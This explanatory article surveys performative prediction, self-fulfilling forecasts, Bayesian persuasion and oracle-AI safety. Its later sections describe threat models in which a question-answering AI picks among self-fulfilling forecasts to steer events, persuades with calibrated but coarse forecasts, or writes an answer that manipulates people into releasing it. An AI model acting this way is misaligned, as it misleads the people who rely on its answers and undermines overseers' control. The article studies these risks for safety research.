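# Partial agency in AI predictors: how an honest system can still steer outcomes through the predictions it makes

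## What it means for an honest predictor to steer events

A predictor is a system that outputs probabilities or statements about what is or will be the case. Weather models, credit-scoring programs and language models that answer questions about the future are all predictors. Tomorrow's rain does not depend on what the weather service announces today, but a forecast can affect an outcome when people act on it. For example, a lender who expects a borrower to default may charge that borrower more, and the higher payments make default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term "performative" to machine learning for forecasts that influence the outcome they aim to predict.

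AI safety researchers are interested in predictors because a system that only answers questions, known as an oracle AI, seems safer than one that acts. Its safety depends partly on what happens when its answers change events. Partial agency, a term the AI researcher Abram Demski introduced in 2019, describes a system that optimises through some channels of influence and ignores others. For example, a predictor might adjust its forecasts to fit the world without ever adjusting the world to fit them. But several different forecasts can each fit the world once people have heard them, so the aim of fitting the world does not determine which one the predictor gives.

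### Paying for an honest forecast

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster with belief q gets a higher expected score by reporting q than by reporting anything else. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use this standard definition of a good scoring rule in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

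The quadratic score is an example. It takes twice the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and subtracts the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast:

S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here i is the outcome that occurred and pᵢ is its forecast probability. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% but considers announcing a different probability.

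| Announced chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score when the chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Exaggerating a 70% forecast of rain to 90% raises the score by 0.16 on a wet day and lowers it by 0.64 on a dry one. Wet days are more common, but not by enough to make up the difference. For any yes-or-no event, announcing p while believing q lowers the expected score by 2(p − q)², which is zero only when the two are equal. The subtracted squares remove the incentive to exaggerate. If the score were simply 2pᵢ, announcing 100% would average 1.4, against 1.16 for the honest 70%.

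Like the quadratic score, the logarithmic score is strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome, and its negative is the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models.

Every row of the table assumes a 70% chance of rain. This is harmless for rain, which a forecast doesn't affect, but the guarantee of honesty depends on it. If announcing a forecast changes the chance of the event, each row needs its own probability, and an honest report may no longer have the highest expected score.

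### The bank that might fail

A reaction function f maps each announced probability p to f(p), the probability that the event has once p is announced. For rain, f is a flat line because the chance stays at 70% whatever the weather service announces.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which f is far from flat. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run after an announcement of p is

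f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the newspaper prints 30%, readers are mildly reassured and the chance of a run becomes 24.6%. If it prints 75%, enough readers get scared to raise the chance to 77.2%. Both forecasts become wrong once people read them. At 10%, 60% and 90%, however, one of the three brackets is zero, so the correction is zero and the chance of a run, f(p), equals the printed forecast, p.

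A forecast with f(p) = p is a fixed point, meaning it remains correct after it is announced. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, since an honest prediction equals what the predictor believes given that it makes that prediction. An AI that reports 30% while expecting the report to lower the chance to 24.6% is giving readers a number it does not believe will be correct once announced. The standard also has a practical basis, since readers can conclude very little from a reported number that may be far from the resulting chance.

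Honest forecasts in this sense usually exist. If f has no jumps, f(p) must equal p somewhere, because f(p) is at least p when p is zero and at most p when p is one. There is exactly one such point if raising the forecast by one point always changes the chance of the event by less than some fixed fraction of a point. The bank's depositors react more strongly than this around 60%, where one extra point in the newspaper's forecast adds about 1.2 points to the chance of a run, so more than one fixed point is possible.

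Honesty therefore narrows the possible reports from every number between 0% and 100% to three, but it doesn't determine which of the three the newspaper prints. That choice matters greatly to the depositors. Across ten such banks, there would be one run on average if the newspaper always printed 10%, and nine if it always printed 90%. Either forecast would be honest. Readers couldn't tell from the printed figure that another honest one was available, because in the set-up of Oesterheld and colleagues the forecaster knows f and the person who asks for the forecast does not.

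### Honest, accurate, calibrated, harmless

The bank example can sound like a trick because people use "honest" loosely. *Representation Engineering* (2023) draws the usual distinction between an honest model, which asserts what it thinks is true, and a truthful model, which avoids asserting what is false. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), dishonesty likewise means stating something the system believes is false, while incompetence means stating a falsehood the system believes is true. But usage varies, and the definition of honesty in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) covers both what a model believes and what is factually accurate.

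The narrower sense is the useful one here, because an honest predictor can be wrong. If the newspaper's AI doesn't know that depositors read newspapers, it might put the chance of a run at 30% whatever anyone prints. It then honestly reports 30%, and the chance turns out to be 24.6% because its model of the world is wrong. This assumes that the system has beliefs that one could compare with its reports. Oesterheld and colleagues state this assumption, and the Singapore document acknowledges that honesty has no operational meaning where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true.

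When a calibrated forecaster assigns events a 90% chance, about nine in ten of them happen. But a forecaster can be calibrated overall and still mislead people about individual claims. *Truthful AI* (2021) gives the example of a system that assigns 90% to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one. The system is perfectly calibrated, yet it misleads its listeners slightly about the true statements and badly about the false one.

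Calibration is an even weaker check on a forecaster when forecasts are performative, because the forecaster helps to produce the record it is checked against. Perdomo and colleagues point out that a forecast can be calibrated against the outcomes that follow when people act on it, rather than against past outcomes. The newspaper that always prints 90% and the one that always prints 10% both have excellent records, so an auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would pass them both.

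The 90% forecast is honest, accurate and calibrated, yet it ruins the bank nine times in ten. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes the same combination of accuracy and harm in medical prediction. A dishonest forecast can be slightly better for depositors. Publishing 0% would lower the chance of a run to 8.1%, less than after any honest forecast, at least until readers caught on and the reaction function changed.

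### Having effects, selecting, and tracking outcomes

Three different things tend to go under the name of influence, and much of the disagreement about predictors comes from running them together.

A forecast may steer events simply by having effects on them. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, performativity occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people, which covers a large share of the forecasts anyone would pay for. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that this needs no fix, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answer. A forecast can also have large effects without leaving an honest predictor any choice of forecast. Suppose a deposit guarantee reassures savers, so that printing a probability p makes the chance of a run f(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p. Printing 90% would still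 raise that chance to 50%, but 10% is the only fixed point, so it is the only figure an honest newspaper can print.

In the original example, something has to pick among 10%, 60% and 90%. This selection rule might be a score, the guess from which the system starts its search, the order in which it tries the candidates, or a policy that a person wrote down. In a similar example from Heitzig, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and each of the answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would come true if the oracle gave it. Heitzig argues that whichever answer the oracle gives, it makes a decision about her world on grounds she didn't specify in her question.

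Selection in this sense can take no account of the outcome. Suppose a newspaper's editors always print the lowest honest figure. Asked whether the bank will suffer a run, they print 10%, and the bank probably survives. Now suppose they are asked whether the bank will get through the month without a run. If readers react to the content and ignore the wording, the honest answers are 10%, 40% and 90%. The editors print 10% again, which this time means a 90% chance of a run. The same policy favors survival in one case and a run in the other because it depends only on the size of the number.

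Suppose that the newspaper's owner has bet against the bank's shares and wants the honest forecast that brings on the run. The newspaper will print 90% if the question is whether the bank will fail and 10% if the question is whether it will survive. If depositors came to react the opposite way, the owner would switch the figures. Only this kind of selection resembles pursuing a goal, because the choice of forecast depends on what the forecast brings about.

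The tracking can happen outside the predictor. An editor who keeps whichever version of the software sold more papers last month also selects forecasts by their results, even if each version, like the lowest-figure policy, ignores those results. The outcome also need not be one that any person wants. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, describes a "consequence-aware" oracle that compares the futures its possible answers would produce and aims for the one it can predict with least uncertainty. Such an oracle would be indifferent to the bank itself but would still favor whichever outcome for the bank made the future easier to predict.

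The existence of several honest answers does not show that an oracle is choosing among them to steer events. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a model that predicts a falling stock market, sets off a sell-off and so turns out right, and concludes that the model "is selecting its actions to influence the world". That follows if the model compared the possible futures and preferred the crash, but not if it merely stopped at the first self-consistent answer it found. Rubi and Johannes allow for this second possibility. An oracle that does not connect its own answer with the world it is modelling might still work through a chain of copies of itself, each predicting the next, and settle on a fixed point that no objective picked out. They think this could be safer, though still worrying, because nobody would know in advance which fixed point it would reach.

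Heitzig's concern still applies despite this distinction. A capable system could learn to use any freedom to choose, so a blind selection rule today doesn't guarantee that the system will still select blindly after more training. Even a rule that stays blind can do a lot of damage. If the editors always ask whether a bank will survive, their policy of choosing the lowest figure will bring down one bank after another.

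That counts as steering in the broad sense of making some outcomes systematically more likely than others, whether or not anyone intends it. The machine-learning literature often uses the word more narrowly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, contrast steering with learning, and *Performative Power* (2022) explains the contrast using a firm that wants its model to make fewer errors. The firm can learn, by fitting the model to people as they currently behave, or it can steer, by taking the model's effect on people into account and moving them toward behavior the model predicts well. Steering in this narrower sense always depends on how the model affects outcomes.

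### What "non-agentic" can mean

Designers often describe question-answering systems as non-agentic, and the bank example shows why that label needs explaining. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026), a non-technical overview from the research organisation LawZero, divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Each is a matter of degree, and a system is agentic to the extent that it has a lot of all three.

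Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. The newspaper's AI can only output one number, but its affordances are larger than this suggests because Fornasiere and colleagues also count how much each choice affects outcomes, which depends on who reads the newspaper. A larger circulation would give the system more influence without any change to its software.

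A goal-directed system has preferences about the environment and favours behaviour that serves them. More exactly, it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a classifier that learns by maximising the likelihood of its data has no such preference, but it does if its designers artificially give one class double weight. A language model that has learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a model of that text, though instruction tuning or reinforcement learning can easily make it goal-directed.

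The classifier example is convincing as long as the classifier's output doesn't affect the labels. When it does, an ordinary scoring rule can rank one honest forecast above another, so whether a training objective is neutral depends partly on the reaction function. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor that takes its own effects into account may have an incentive to select self-fulfilling outputs.

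They define intelligence as the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, including memory and the ability to reason. It matters in the bank example because a predictor with a better model of people finds all three fixed points, while one with a crude picture of the depositors might find only one and have nothing to choose between.

A system can be called "non-agentic" because it has few affordances, meaning it can do little, or because it lacks goal-directedness, meaning it has no goals about outcomes. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Confining an AI to answering questions limits its affordances, but something in the system, or in the process that trained it, may still track the results of the answers. LawZero aims to restrict both affordances and goal-directedness without limiting intelligence.

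*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical argument for that design. The paper rules out goal-directedness, so its predictor may forecast what scheming people will do and what its own published answers will cause, but may not choose its answers for the sake of those results. It defines "honest" as calibrated, fair and non-strategic, with no utility function over an answer's effects influencing the answer. An honest predictor can still make mistakes, and the safety argument does not cover harm from uncoordinated honest errors or from people who misuse a sound predictor. This definition is considerably stricter than the fixed-point standard. If the newspaper's AI prints 90% because it favours a run, Oesterheld and colleagues would count the forecast as honest, but Bengio and colleagues would not.

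## Public forecasts in economics and sociology, 1928 to 2011

In the 1920s, advances in statistics gave many economists hope of predicting the course of the economy. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in his 1928 habilitation thesis that this hope was mistaken. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he believed that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that invalidated it. He thought this problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions about nature.

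### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

Suppose wheat would sell for 120 a tonne if nobody published a forecast. An economist publishes a forecast of 120, farmers plant more wheat in response, and the price falls to 80. If she had foreseen this and published 80, farmers would have planted less and the price would have been 120. Here a forecast of P leads to a price of 200 − P, so changing the forecast to match the price it produced only leads to another error. *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, describes this infinite regress as the original reason for doubting that correct public forecasts of social events were possible.

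Other forecasts make themselves true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. His opening example is a rumour that ruins a solvent bank, but his main subject was racial prejudice in the United States. White trade unionists excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of unemployed Black workers, shut out of the unions, took jobs with employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to the unionists to confirm their belief. Merton argued that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, and his evidence was that it virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted Black workers.

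Merton counted a prophecy as self-fulfilling only if the belief behind it was false at the start. He thought such prophecies produced a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite what happened as proof that he was right all along. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) makes a similar point about machines, that a system that learns from its errors gets no signal that anything is wrong when a mistaken prediction comes true.

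An honest forecast at a fixed point doesn't quite fit Merton's definition, because his self-fulfilling prophecy starts from a false belief. His depositors believe that the bank is already insolvent when it isn't, and the bank fails as a result. If the bank instead fails after a newspaper prints a 90% chance of a run, the forecast can have been correct from the moment of publication, because the newspaper was predicting what would happen once people had read the number.

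*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) raises a different problem with requiring that the belief be false. Suppose police attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. It is hard to say whether the police were wrong to think the crowd violent, because the crowd may have had no settled disposition before the attack. Biggs instead asks what would have happened if the police had held back. If the crowd would have dispersed peacefully, the police's belief was at least arbitrary, meaning that a different belief would have created a different reality. He therefore replaces "false" with "false or arbitrary" in the definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

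The newspaper's forecast is arbitrary, since 10% would have been just as correct as 90%. Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what is causing what. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, but he doesn't count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy because they know that is the reason. Readers who think a 90% forecast merely reports the bank's condition do misunderstand their own part in the outcome, even though the number is right.

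### The existence proof of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, offered an answer to Morgenstern. They distinguished private forecasts, which forecasters keep to themselves, from public ones, which can change events, and asked when a public forecast would still come true. In the wheat example, the economist needs a price P that equals 200 − P, which is 100. If she publishes 100, farmers plant the amount of wheat that makes the price 100. Herbert Simon published a similar argument, also in 1954.

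She could never have reached this figure by repeatedly correcting her forecast, because it would have alternated between 120 and 80 forever. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that a forecaster eventually arrives at a correct forecast after a series of failed ones. Grunberg and Modigliani replied that he had misunderstood it. The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but it does not show that any particular series of corrections leads to it.

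Simon wrote about elections. In a bandwagon effect, voters move towards the candidate whom the polls show ahead, and in an underdog effect they move towards the one behind. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but her share falls by 0.3 of a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. Her share after a forecast of p is then f(p) = 0.75 − 0.3p. If a pollster publishes the private forecast of 60%, she will get 57%, but a published forecast of 57.7% will be correct.

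The general proof needs only two assumptions. The outcome must lie within fixed limits, as a vote share or a probability does, and the reaction function f must be continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. Let g(p) be the gap between the outcome and the forecast:

g(p) = f(p) − p

As in the bank example, the gap g cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. Since f is continuous, so is g. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function takes every value between its values at the two ends of an interval. So g equals zero at some forecast p*, where f(p*) = p*.

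Simon's version of the argument uses a drawing of a square, with the forecast on the horizontal side, the outcome on the vertical side, and a diagonal along which the two are equal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without leaving the square or lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal.

For forecasts of several numbers, such as the vote shares of five parties or the prices of many goods, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies to any set of points that is closed (it includes its own boundary), bounded (it has a limited size) and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). It states that every continuous function from such a set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The possible vote shares of five parties form such a set, so if the actual shares depend continuously on the published forecast, at least one forecast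 will come true if published.

### When several forecasts are correct

The proof guarantees at least one correct forecast but doesn't limit their number. Suppose 35% of voters always support candidate A, 35% always support candidate B, and the remaining 30% want to be on the winning side. These remaining voters all choose B if the poll gives A 45% or less, all choose A if it gives her 55% or more, and divide smoothly in between. A published forecast of 35%, 50% or 65% for A would then come true. An honest pollster can elect either candidate, or produce a tie, by choosing which of the three to publish.

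The pollster never has this choice under an underdog effect. If a higher forecast always lowers the outcome, the gap g(p) falls as p rises and can equal zero only once. There can be several fixed points only if the reaction strongly reinforces the forecast over part of its range, as the reaction of the bank's depositors does around 60%.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, similarly distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding traffic jams, from "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do, such as depositors in a bank run. In his model, a public forecast in a population with many hermits can be correct if the forecaster can make a correct private forecast. In a population of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even if no correct private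 forecast is possible, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge.

Economists later built the idea of a fixed point into their theories. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the 1954 proofs were a foundation for John Muth's 1961 work on rational expectations, in which people's expectations match the outcomes they help to produce. Multiple fixed points reappeared in the 1980s in theories of "sunspot" equilibria. If several sets of expectations would each prove correct, an event with no bearing on the economy, such as a sunspot, can act as a selection rule that has no goal but determines which set people adopt.

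Even a unique fixed point can be hard to find. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation that governs the market, including how far suppliers believe the forecast. If they believe it half as much, the correct forecast changes. He also describes Rothschild's 1964 extension of the model, in which the market price never settles if the public forecast is even slightly wrong.

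### Is the public's reaction continuous?

If the outcome does not vary continuously with the forecast, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a health agency runs a vaccination campaign whenever the published chance of an outbreak is above 50%. The chance is 20% with the campaign and 80% without it. A forecast of 80% triggers the campaign and lowers the chance to 20%, while a forecast of 20% means no campaign and a chance of 80%. No other forecast can be correct, because the chance is always either 20% or 80%.

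Several critics thought that real reactions to forecasts were often discontinuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* cites a 1995 argument by Henshel that continuous reaction functions are socially unrealistic, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem rarely applies. Barrow (1998) wrote in *In short*, a letter to a newspaper, that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". A voter chooses one candidate or another, so a vote share can only move in steps. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* objects that the real burden of Simon's proof is "protosociological", meaning that it lies in prior assumptions about society rather than in the mathematics. Simon replied to critics in 1982 and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

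Barrow's objection is correct for a forecast of exactly what each person will do, but weaker for forecasts of probabilities. The forum post *Fixed points and free will* points out that Brouwer's theorem still applies if each person chooses at random among discrete options, with probabilities that change continuously with the forecast. A voter satisfies this condition if she becomes slightly more likely to choose candidate A as A's polling improves.

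The steps also matter less in a large population. Suppose every voter has a fixed threshold and switches sides as soon as the forecast passes it. The vote share then moves in jumps, so there may be no exact fixed point. But if no more than 1% of voters switch at the same number, the outcome minus the forecast cannot jump by more than one point. That difference is zero or above when the forecast is 0%, and zero or below when the forecast is 100%, so there is some forecast that would be off by at most one point. The critics' objection is therefore strongest when many people share a threshold, or when one powerful institution responds to one, as the health agency does.

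Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, drops the continuity assumption by letting the forecaster randomise. The forecaster also doesn't need to know the reaction function. An algorithm publishes a forecast, observes the outcome and adjusts its forecasting rule so that errors cancel out over time, even if an opponent who sees each forecast picks the outcome. After many rounds, the forecaster makes predictions using rules picked at random from all those used so far. Perdomo proves that these forecasts match outcomes on average across a chosen collection of tests, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

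The outbreak example shows how weak this guarantee is. The forecaster could toss a coin each season and publish either 50%, which triggers no campaign, or 51%, which does. Outbreaks would then happen in half of all seasons, so a test that groups forecasts of about 50% together would find almost no error. But an outbreak would follow 80% of the 50% forecasts and only 20% of the 51% forecasts. A forecaster who knew how the agency reacts would not believe either number when publishing it, so the forecasts could pass the test without being honest.

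Perdomo also shows that a forecaster can pass very demanding tests of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. For example, a forecaster might give every student a 50% chance of passing an exam, and teachers might respond in a way that makes a random half of the students pass. The forecast is correct but doesn't help identify which students will pass, although a different forecast might have led to results that were easy to predict.

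A correct public forecast may also fail to exist for reasons other than jumps in how people react to it. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied an economy in which people trade under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Truthful evidence that doubles the convictions

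A forecaster can influence people even when the forecast has no effect on the event. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, rather than by changing people's incentives or making an action easier. The standard example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), involves a prosecutor and a judge.

The judge and the prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can't lie or hide anything, because the law requires him to report the full result of his investigation. But he chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the judge knows what he chose.

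If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he establishes the truth in every case, she convicts 30%. But he can get more convictions with a less precise investigation. Suppose it incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of these 60 are guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict them all.

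| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Establishes the truth in every case | 30 | 100 |
| Incriminates the guilty and three in seven of the innocent | 60 | 70 |

The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and she correctly assigns a 50% probability of guilt to each defendant she convicts. Yet the evidence doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. She is right 70% of the time, and she would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without looking at it.

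No investigation could produce more than 60 convictions. A rational judge's beliefs must average out to the 30% she started with, since evidence that makes her more suspicious in some cases must make her less suspicious in others. If she convicts a share c of defendants, each with at least a 50% probability of guilt, then 0.5c cannot exceed 0.3, so c is at most 0.6. To reach this limit, the prosecutor must bring the judge to exactly 50% in the cases he wins and leave her certain of innocence in the cases he loses, because any suspicion left in an acquittal could have supported more convictions.

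Kamenica and Gentzkow generalise this with a graph of the sender's expected payoff for each belief the receiver might hold. The prosecutor's graph is zero below 50% and one at 50% or above. The sender can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the graph by splitting the receiver's belief into two possibilities. The line from certain innocence (payoff zero) to a belief of 50% (payoff one) has a height of 0.6 at the starting belief of 30%. The sender does best by revealing everything if the graph curves upwards everywhere (a convex payoff), and by revealing nothing if it curves downwards everywhere (a concave one).

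### Calibrated forecasts can hide information

The prosecutor's scheme works because the law requires him to report whatever he finds. Forecasters usually face no such law, but their audience may check past forecasts against outcomes. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) study an expert who issues forecasts period after period to someone who trusts the forecasts as long as they stay calibrated.

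In their example, each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. A truthful forecaster therefore announces an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who announces 100% and 0% instead soon fails the check, because it rains on only about 80% of the days given a 100% forecast. But a forecaster who announces only 60% or 40% can pass by mixing the two kinds of day. If two-thirds of the days labelled 60% come after a wet day and one-third come after a dry one, it will rain on 60% of them.

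Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, a calibrated forecaster can depart from the true chances of rain only by merging days with different chances and announcing their average, so the forecasts can't be more extreme than the truth. The proof assumes that the process producing the weather is stationary and ergodic, meaning roughly that its statistical behaviour stays the same and a long record reveals it.

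Suppose the chance of rain is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the rest. The forecaster also sells umbrellas, and people buy one whenever the announced chance is at least 60%. Truthful forecasts sell umbrellas on half of all days. The forecaster can instead announce 60% on every day with an 80% chance of rain and on half of the days with a 20% chance. It will rain on 60% of those days, so the forecasts are still calibrated, but umbrellas now sell on three-quarters of all days. The forecasts don't affect the weather, so the reaction function for rain is flat and has only one fixed point on any given day, but the forecaster has still changed what people do.

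If the penalty for failing the check is high enough, the most the expert can achieve is what a sender could achieve in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. Jain and Perchet conclude that a calibration test can replace the legal duty that bound the prosecutor. They also show that people who act on calibrated forecasts do at least as well in the long run as if they had picked the best single action and always taken it. This guarantee is modest, since the judge in the prosecutor example received only that much.

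But the umbrella seller is not honest in the fixed-point sense. When she announces 60% on a day with an 80% chance of rain, she doesn't believe her own number. The calibration test misses this, but a strictly proper scoring rule would penalize it. Under the quadratic score, she would lose 0.08 in expectation on such a day, and 0.32 on a day with a 20% chance. The prosecutor, by contrast, believes the 50% he reports, because he never learns which of the incriminated defendants are guilty. To persuade people without saying anything she disbelieves, the umbrella seller would also have to limit what she learns, by choosing instruments that can't distinguish some of the dry days from the wet ones.

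### Why persuasion needs an aim

Unlike selective disclosure, the choice among fixed points can be unavoidable. A pollster who faces a bandwagon has to pick one of three correct forecasts to publish an honest one at all, and almost anything can decide which. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a procedure that starts from a guess, works out what would happen if it were published, takes that result as the next guess and repeats. In the bandwagon example, a starting guess of 44% leads to 35%, and a guess of 56% leads to 65%. The starting guess therefore determines who wins the election, even if nobody chose it with the candidates in mind.

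The umbrella seller doesn't have to choose in this way, because she can always report what she believes. A forecast can be coarse by accident, for instance because good instruments are expensive, and this may well change what people do. But accidental coarseness is very unlikely to serve someone's interests as well as possible. If the prosecutor's investigation incriminated 31 of the 70 innocent defendants instead of 30, the probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty would fall to 49% and the judge would convict nobody. To get 60 convictions, the prosecutor has to know the judge's threshold and design the investigation around it.

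The aim can belong to whoever designs the forecasting system. Jain and Perchet apply their model to a financial platform that gains from precise forecasts but also from the time users spend on it, which precise forecasts reduce. Coarse forecasts may then earn the platform more than truthful ones. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) gives a method for training such a predictor from limited data. The method considers only predictors calibrated for the decisions people base on them, and selects the one with the highest payoff for the sender. The resulting predictor need not contain any representation of the sender's interests, because the training objective already accounts for them.

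## Question-answering AI and attempts to cut the link from answer to outcome, 2012 to 2019

AI safety researchers took up the same problem for a forecaster that might understand its audience far better than any pollster does. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed ways of controlling an oracle AI, which only answers questions. They worried that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, might have flawed goals and could do great damage if it controlled factories or bank accounts. With an oracle, a person has to read each answer and decide what to do about it.

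### Why confine an AI to answering questions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared oracles with "genies", which carry out one command and then wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which act without waiting for commands. Engineers can seal an oracle off from everything but one output channel, and they can put the same question to several oracles and compare the answers. But these measures offer little protection against an operator who uses the oracle foolishly. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom allowed that an oracle could be either a tool that isn't agent-like or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a later attempt to build the first kind, called Scientist AI, which explains events and estimates their probabilities.

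A rule that AI may only answer questions is also easy to state. Steven Byrnes argued in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) that outside auditors would have at least a chance of verifying that an advanced AI did nothing except put pixels on a screen, whereas a limit on an AI agent's impact would be much blurrier. He was answering the objection that oracles would lose out to agents, which can do more because they act for themselves. In 2022 he added a note that the post has some errors and no longer reflects his thinking. His rule would permit any forecast, even one that starts a bank run, because the AI would still only be putting pixels on a screen.

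In an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that answering hard questions takes a powerful search. An AI with that goal would acquire subgoals such as improving its own code and gathering information, and he thought it was dangerous to be near optimisation that strong. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) concluded that oracles are strictly safer than general AIs but still not particularly safe, because people can fall for traps and social engineering or come to depend on the oracle.

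*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) turned this worry into a simple model. The oracle receives a question and picks one output from everything it could write. Most outputs just end the episode, which is one round of question, answer and reward. At least one would eventually get people to release the oracle. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward picks that output. The model is deliberately pessimistic. Nobody knows how easily an answer could manipulate its readers, but a design that is safe with an arbitrarily capable oracle should also be safe with a weaker one.

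### Accurate forecasts far from what would have happened

An oracle with no interest in escaping can still change events if its developers reward it for accurate forecasts. *Predicting perverse donors*, by Armstrong, describes a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and could give anything up to £2,000,000. Before handing the cheque over, the donor asks the charity to predict the amount, then writes a new cheque for £1 less than the prediction. If the charity predicts £1,000,000, it receives £999,999, and any other prediction above zero is also £1 too high. The only accurate prediction is zero, which leaves the charity with nothing. If the donor adds £1 instead, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

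Only the direction of the adjustment and the limits of the range affect either result. The original cheque doesn't matter, and the adjustment could be as small as a penny. A donor who could also fine the charity would therefore push the accurate prediction down to the largest possible fine. This is why Armstrong says that self-confirming predictions, his term for fixed points, can be arbitrarily bad. Accepting rough accuracy doesn't solve the problem. One could build the example so that predictions miss by £2 everywhere except in one chosen region, where they miss by £1, and the best forecasts would then lie in that region.

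The construction relies on a donor who changes the gift by a full pound for every pound the prediction changes. Suppose the donor instead moves only halfway from the original £1,000,000 to the predicted sum before taking off £1. The accurate prediction is then £999,998, which is £2 below the original. If the donor moves a fraction c of the way, the accurate prediction is 1/(1 − c) pounds below the original. This gap is £1,000 when c is 0.999 and grows without limit as c approaches one. So a small quirk in how people react changes the accurate prediction greatly only if they follow the prediction almost exactly. Armstrong found the donor implausible. He thought real self-confirming predictions, for instance in politics, mostly occur where events could have gone several ways anyway.

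He was more worried about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a million-dollar company with a yearly profit of $100,000 asks a capable AI to predict next year's profit. If the AI answers zero, the owner may conclude that it has foreseen some disaster and close the company, which makes the forecast correct. If it answers ten million, the owner may look for the one risky project that could earn that much, cancel everything else to pay for it, and succeed. Either forecast completely changes what the owner does, so there is no reason to expect the result to resemble what would have happened without it.

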